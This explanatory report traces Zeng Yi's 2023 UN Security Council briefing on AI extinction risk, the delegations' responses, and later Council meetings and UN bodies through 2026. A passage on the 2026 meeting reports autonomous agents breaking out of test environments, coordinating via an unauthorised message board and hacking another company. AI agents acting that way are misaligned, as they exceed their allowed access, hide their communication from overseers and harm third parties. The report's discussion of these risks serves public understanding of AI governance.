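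The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance makes a more hopeful argument in the symbiosis principles. It argues that because superintelligence by definition surpasses people in every cognitive ability, it will probably surpass them in empathy and altruism too. This confuses two meanings of empathy, the ability to read other people's feelings and the motive to care about them. A good con artist, for example, can read people's feelings without caring about them.

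Timing is another difficulty. Zeng himself says in the slides that people's minds change far more slowly than an AI that can evolve by itself, and that aligning people with the future is harder than aligning AI with people.

On the panel, Zeng replied to Krueger's comparison with the species people have driven extinct. He said the comparison described people as they are now, and that they had an opportunity to become more humane and to teach AI to be "super altruistic". Krueger agreed that the future could be very good, but thought the present course would probably go terribly wrong and that society needed more time. Zeng's reply shows at most that a good outcome is possible, and gives no reason to think people will change in time.

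### Zeng's position since the briefing

Zeng's ideas now have institutional support. He became the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which the city's economy and information technology bureau supervises, according to the Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University. A related Beijing laboratory aims to guide superintelligence "toward harmonious coexistence with humanity", in the words of the Liu Chao Lab's *Laboratory Profile*. The institute is separate from China's national AI safety body, which also lists Zeng among its leading figures. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the national body as a coalition of existing institutions.

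Zeng's views have changed most on what should be done about superintelligence. He had signed the pause letter in 2023, but he did not ask the Council to stop anything. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement, soon signed by almost 65,000 people, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Zeng backed the statement and told Sanders that there was still no scientific evidence and no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

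He has also become less confident that a complete solution exists. In 2023 he thought it might take decades to find. On the panel he said that AI with a mathematical guarantee of total safety may be impossible, and cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who proved limits on what can be proved or computed. This overstates their results, which rule out a method that works in every case, but people can still prove that particular programs have particular properties. His practical advice, to make AI as safe as possible before making it more powerful, does not depend on the theorems.

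Zeng still says that current AI only processes information, and he told Sanders that it does not know what people mean by love. He still wants people to make the decision on nuclear weapons. *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), covers his remarks at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026. Zeng, by then a professor at Renmin University, repeated in nearly the same words as his published 2023 text that AI might replace humans and cause their extinction. He added that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI.

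Zeng's views do not fit easily with opinion in either Washington or Beijing. After the panel, a *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's hopes for cooperation with China a dangerous fantasy. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Zeng called for slowing down AI development in February 2026. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival, but jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that it did not call for slowing down.

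Zeng's support for the ban is hard to reconcile with co-alignment. The statement requires broad scientific agreement on safety before anyone builds a superintelligence. But the last step of co-alignment needs an AI at or above human level as a partner, so nobody can test it on a superintelligence until someone has built one. Researchers can test the earlier steps on weaker systems, but Zeng has not said what results would be enough to lift the ban.

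## How did governments and commentators respond, and what became of his proposals to the UN?

Zeng asked the Security Council to consider a working group on AI, and said that the UN "must play a central role" in a global framework for developing and governing AI. No member responded to the working group proposal. Most already agreed with some version of his position on the UN's role.

Zeng wanted the working group to study near-term and long-term challenges and help Council members with their decisions. According to the UN Security Council's meeting record, he argued that work "at the expert level" would be more flexible and scientific, and that consensus would be easier to reach there. He did not say who the experts would be. The Council often uses "experts" to mean the diplomats who handle a subject for each delegation, and its existing working groups consist of all 15 members and decide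 by consensus. A group like that would have the same disagreements as the Council. Independent scientists might agree more readily about what AI can do, but they could not settle the governments' main disagreement, which was about who should have authority over AI.

### The responses in the chamber

Seven members thanked Zeng by name, but only Switzerland quoted him. Its ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, repeated his line that "AI should never, ever pretend to be human" to support her call for human-centred AI. She had opened her speech by quoting the kind of statement Zeng had just objected to. A robot called Ameca had told a journalist "I believe it is only a matter of time" before thousands of robots like it were making a difference.

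Two other delegations had consulted chatbots. Brazil's ambassador read out a paragraph and then said that ChatGPT had written it. Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, had asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace and security, and its answer listed cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation. Polyanskiy nonetheless told the Council that the link between AI and threats to peace was "somewhat artificial" and that artificial intelligence agreed with him.

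No member state used the word "extinction". Mozambique came closest to Zeng's concern when it said that states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. The UN press release makes it sound as if Mozambique thought this evidence already existed, but the statement in the meeting record is conditional. Mozambique did not say what would count as credible evidence. Zeng's briefing probably did not provide it, since he offered an argument and no data. Ecuador's ambassador mentioned the problem of ensuring that AI serves people and does not destroy them, while Albania's described those who warn of a danger to civilisation as "more alarmist".

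Several members doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI. Brazil thought it was too early to treat AI mainly as a security matter, since its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses. It preferred the General Assembly for any long-term discussion. Ghana said that drafting principles should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because all UN members had an equal stake in it.

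Russia's Polyanskiy went further, saying that governments first needed a professional discussion, based on scientific expertise, which would probably take years. This was quite close to Zeng's case for a working group, but Polyanskiy thought specialised forums were already holding the discussion and the Council should not duplicate it. He also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. That morning, Guterres had welcomed calls for a new UN entity, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model, so Russia was rejecting a much stronger institution than the one Zeng had proposed.

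China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN. He wanted people to keep the ability "to press the pause button at critical moments", and he said the world must prevent risks beyond human control and killing by autonomous machines. These positions fit with Zeng's briefing. But Zhang also wanted each country to be free to govern AI in line with its own conditions, whereas Zeng had said some decisions might have to involve the entire human species.

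China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, did not mention the working group. He suggested that the Council "could conduct in-depth studies" of AI in conflicts, and no one else came closer to Zeng's idea. Switzerland and Malta said that the Council should monitor developments, and the United States welcomed further discussion there, but none of them asked for a new body. If Beijing had been using Zeng to float a proposal, Zhang would probably have spoken in its favour, so his silence is modest evidence that the idea was Zeng's own.

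### Reactions outside the chamber

The Associated Press based its headline on Clark's message that the world could not leave AI to big technology companies. The press release gave Zeng more prominence. Its opening summary includes his warning about extinction, but the working group appears much further down.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that extinction had received about 1 per cent of the meeting's time. The estimate is reasonable. One per cent of the 130-minute meeting is 78 seconds. Zeng's two sentences on the subject, about 80 words in total, take well under a minute to say, and the other speakers added a few passing references. Whether this was too little depends on how likely extinction is. Someone who thinks it likely this decade will consider almost everything else discussed at the meeting unimportant by comparison, while Brazil's ambassador would presumably have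 thought a minute was enough.

In 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cited the briefing as a sign that people in China take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. The briefing supports that claim about Zeng himself but is weak evidence about the government, because he gave only his "personal view". Zhang Jun's "pause button" remark is better evidence of official concern, since he was speaking for China.

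The *Global Times* printed Zeng's briefing but did not mention him when it looked back at the 2023 meeting three years later. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) instead recalled China's warning against AI becoming a "runaway horse", the ambassador's phrase. It also reports a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson's statement of 15 September 2026 that China takes AI's inherent risks seriously. Statements like that one are the best starting point for understanding Beijing's position.

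### The Council never set up the group

The Council returned to the subject several times. On 21 October 2024, the Swiss foreign minister chaired a Council briefing on scientific developments. China's new ambassador, Fu (2024), said in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that new technology brought great opportunities and new challenges to peace. That day the Council adopted a presidential statement, which required all 15 members to agree. But the statement concerned science in general and created no body to deal with AI.

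The second formal meeting on AI took place in December 2024. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, presided, and the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li gave briefings. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, praised American leadership on AI governance, including the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. According to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024), Fu said that AI was not a pie for a small group to divide and that a few countries should not determine how the world governs it.

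By the third meeting, on 24 September 2025, the United States had changed its government and its policy on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, an approving opinion piece. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that some members favoured central rules and others national ones.

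The scientific case for concern was more developed by then. The United Nations' transcript of the debate, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, records the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio saying that some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five or ten years. He said that researchers did not know how to build systems that would reliably follow instructions, and that AI might permanently escape human control. He told members to plan for this even if the probability was small, a step missing from Zeng's argument. Bengio also thought that agreements between countries that distrust one another would need technical means of verification.

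On 31 December 2025, four Security Council members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement on AI and security. They pledged to "remain seized of the implications of AI", UN language for keeping the matter under consideration, but took no position on how to govern it. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes this caution to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance. The article reviews the Council's recent work on technology and mentions no working group on AI.

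The Council does not appear to have created a working group on AI since. A group that worked by consensus would achieve little while Russia and the United States both objected to its purpose.

### The 2023 and 2026 meetings compared

France called the next meeting for 23 September 2026. Zhang's article in the *Global Times* wrongly describes it as the second time AI had been on the Council's agenda. It was at least the fourth formal meeting on AI, after those of July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025. But it was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

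In 2023 the Council heard an academic from China and a company founder. In 2026 it heard Bengio and three chief executives, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Clément Delangue (Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models). The *Global Times* had expected the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot to take part too, but *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Xinhua report written after the meeting, lists only the other four. None of the outside briefers at the three later meetings on AI came from a Chinese institution.

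By 2026, Zeng's most unusual claim from 2023 had become almost ordinary. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be a risk to humanity as a whole, a subject his co-founder Clark had not raised in 2023. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI". Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Bengio calling the dangers "real and imminent".

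These speakers could also cite incidents. In July 2026, a group of autonomous agents from Altman's company, OpenAI, had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Delangue's company, Hugging Face. Zeng had feared that AI would exploit human weaknesses, but the breach showed more directly that AI could get out of its developers' control.

The remedies in 2026 were closer to Clark's than to Zeng's. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out what each briefer wanted:

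- Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe.
- Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways for states to verify one another's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control.
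- Delangue wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and more open-source AI.

A standing group of experts could help with nearly all of these measures, but a government could adopt any of them without one. Delangue was the least alarmed of the four. He warned that science-fiction imagery and talking about AI as if it were human could make the public more afraid. Zeng had also objected to treating AI as human, though he worried that people would trust it too much. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

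Among the three largest military powers, the United States changed its position most. In 2023 its representative welcomed Council talks on "when and how to take action" against governments and others who misuse AI. In 2026 Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global governance structure. 尚 and 谭 report that he also rejected rapid progress as a reason to press the pause button. China's ambassador had wanted people to be able to press that button in 2023.

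China's position moved much less. Like Zhang Jun before him, Fu supported international cooperation and complained of powers that sought "digital hegemony". He also urged countries to promote open-source models, which suits China because its companies release many of them. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN, a fair but cautious summary. A government can support a UN framework in general and still reject any particular inspection of its own laboratories.

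Russia still wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Its deputy ambassador said that human control over AI was the first requirement for reducing risk, and Zeng would agree. But Russia wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus, which would give it an effective veto even outside the Council.

Britain drew the opposite conclusion from the briefings. Ed Miliband, its foreign secretary, told the Council that the companies were right that governments could not rely on them to prevent disaster. He promised to seek a single set of global safety standards, but through the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, rather than through the Council.

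### The UN framework

Zeng's call for a UN framework has fared better, though little of this is due to him. Guterres announced an advisory body on AI governance in his speech on 18 July 2023, before Zeng spoke, so Zeng's briefing cannot have prompted it. Zeng later joined the body, whose final report in September 2024 recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. That same month, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that included commitments to set up both.

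In August 2025, the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members and assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, while the dialogue brings governments and others together every year. China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called their creation a significant step forward (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

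The panel does for all UN members some of what Zeng wanted a working group to do for the Council. Brazil and Ghana had asked for this kind of wider participation. The Council can also benefit from the panel's work. Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, briefed Council members in September 2026, shortly after the panel published an account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the Assembly limited both the panel and the dialogue to AI outside the military domain, so they leave out much of peace and security, the subject of the group Zeng proposed.

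The panel and the dialogue also do not amount to a framework of rules, because neither can compel states or companies to act. The panel can advise governments, and the dialogue can help them compare policies. The Center on International Cooperation notes that coalitions of like-minded states, and a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, are developing alongside the UN's work. The UN may eventually bring these efforts together, but it is not yet central to them.

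Governments' interest in AI has grown sharply. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year" (November 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will still have to persuade the US government, which told the Council in September that it did not want such a framework.
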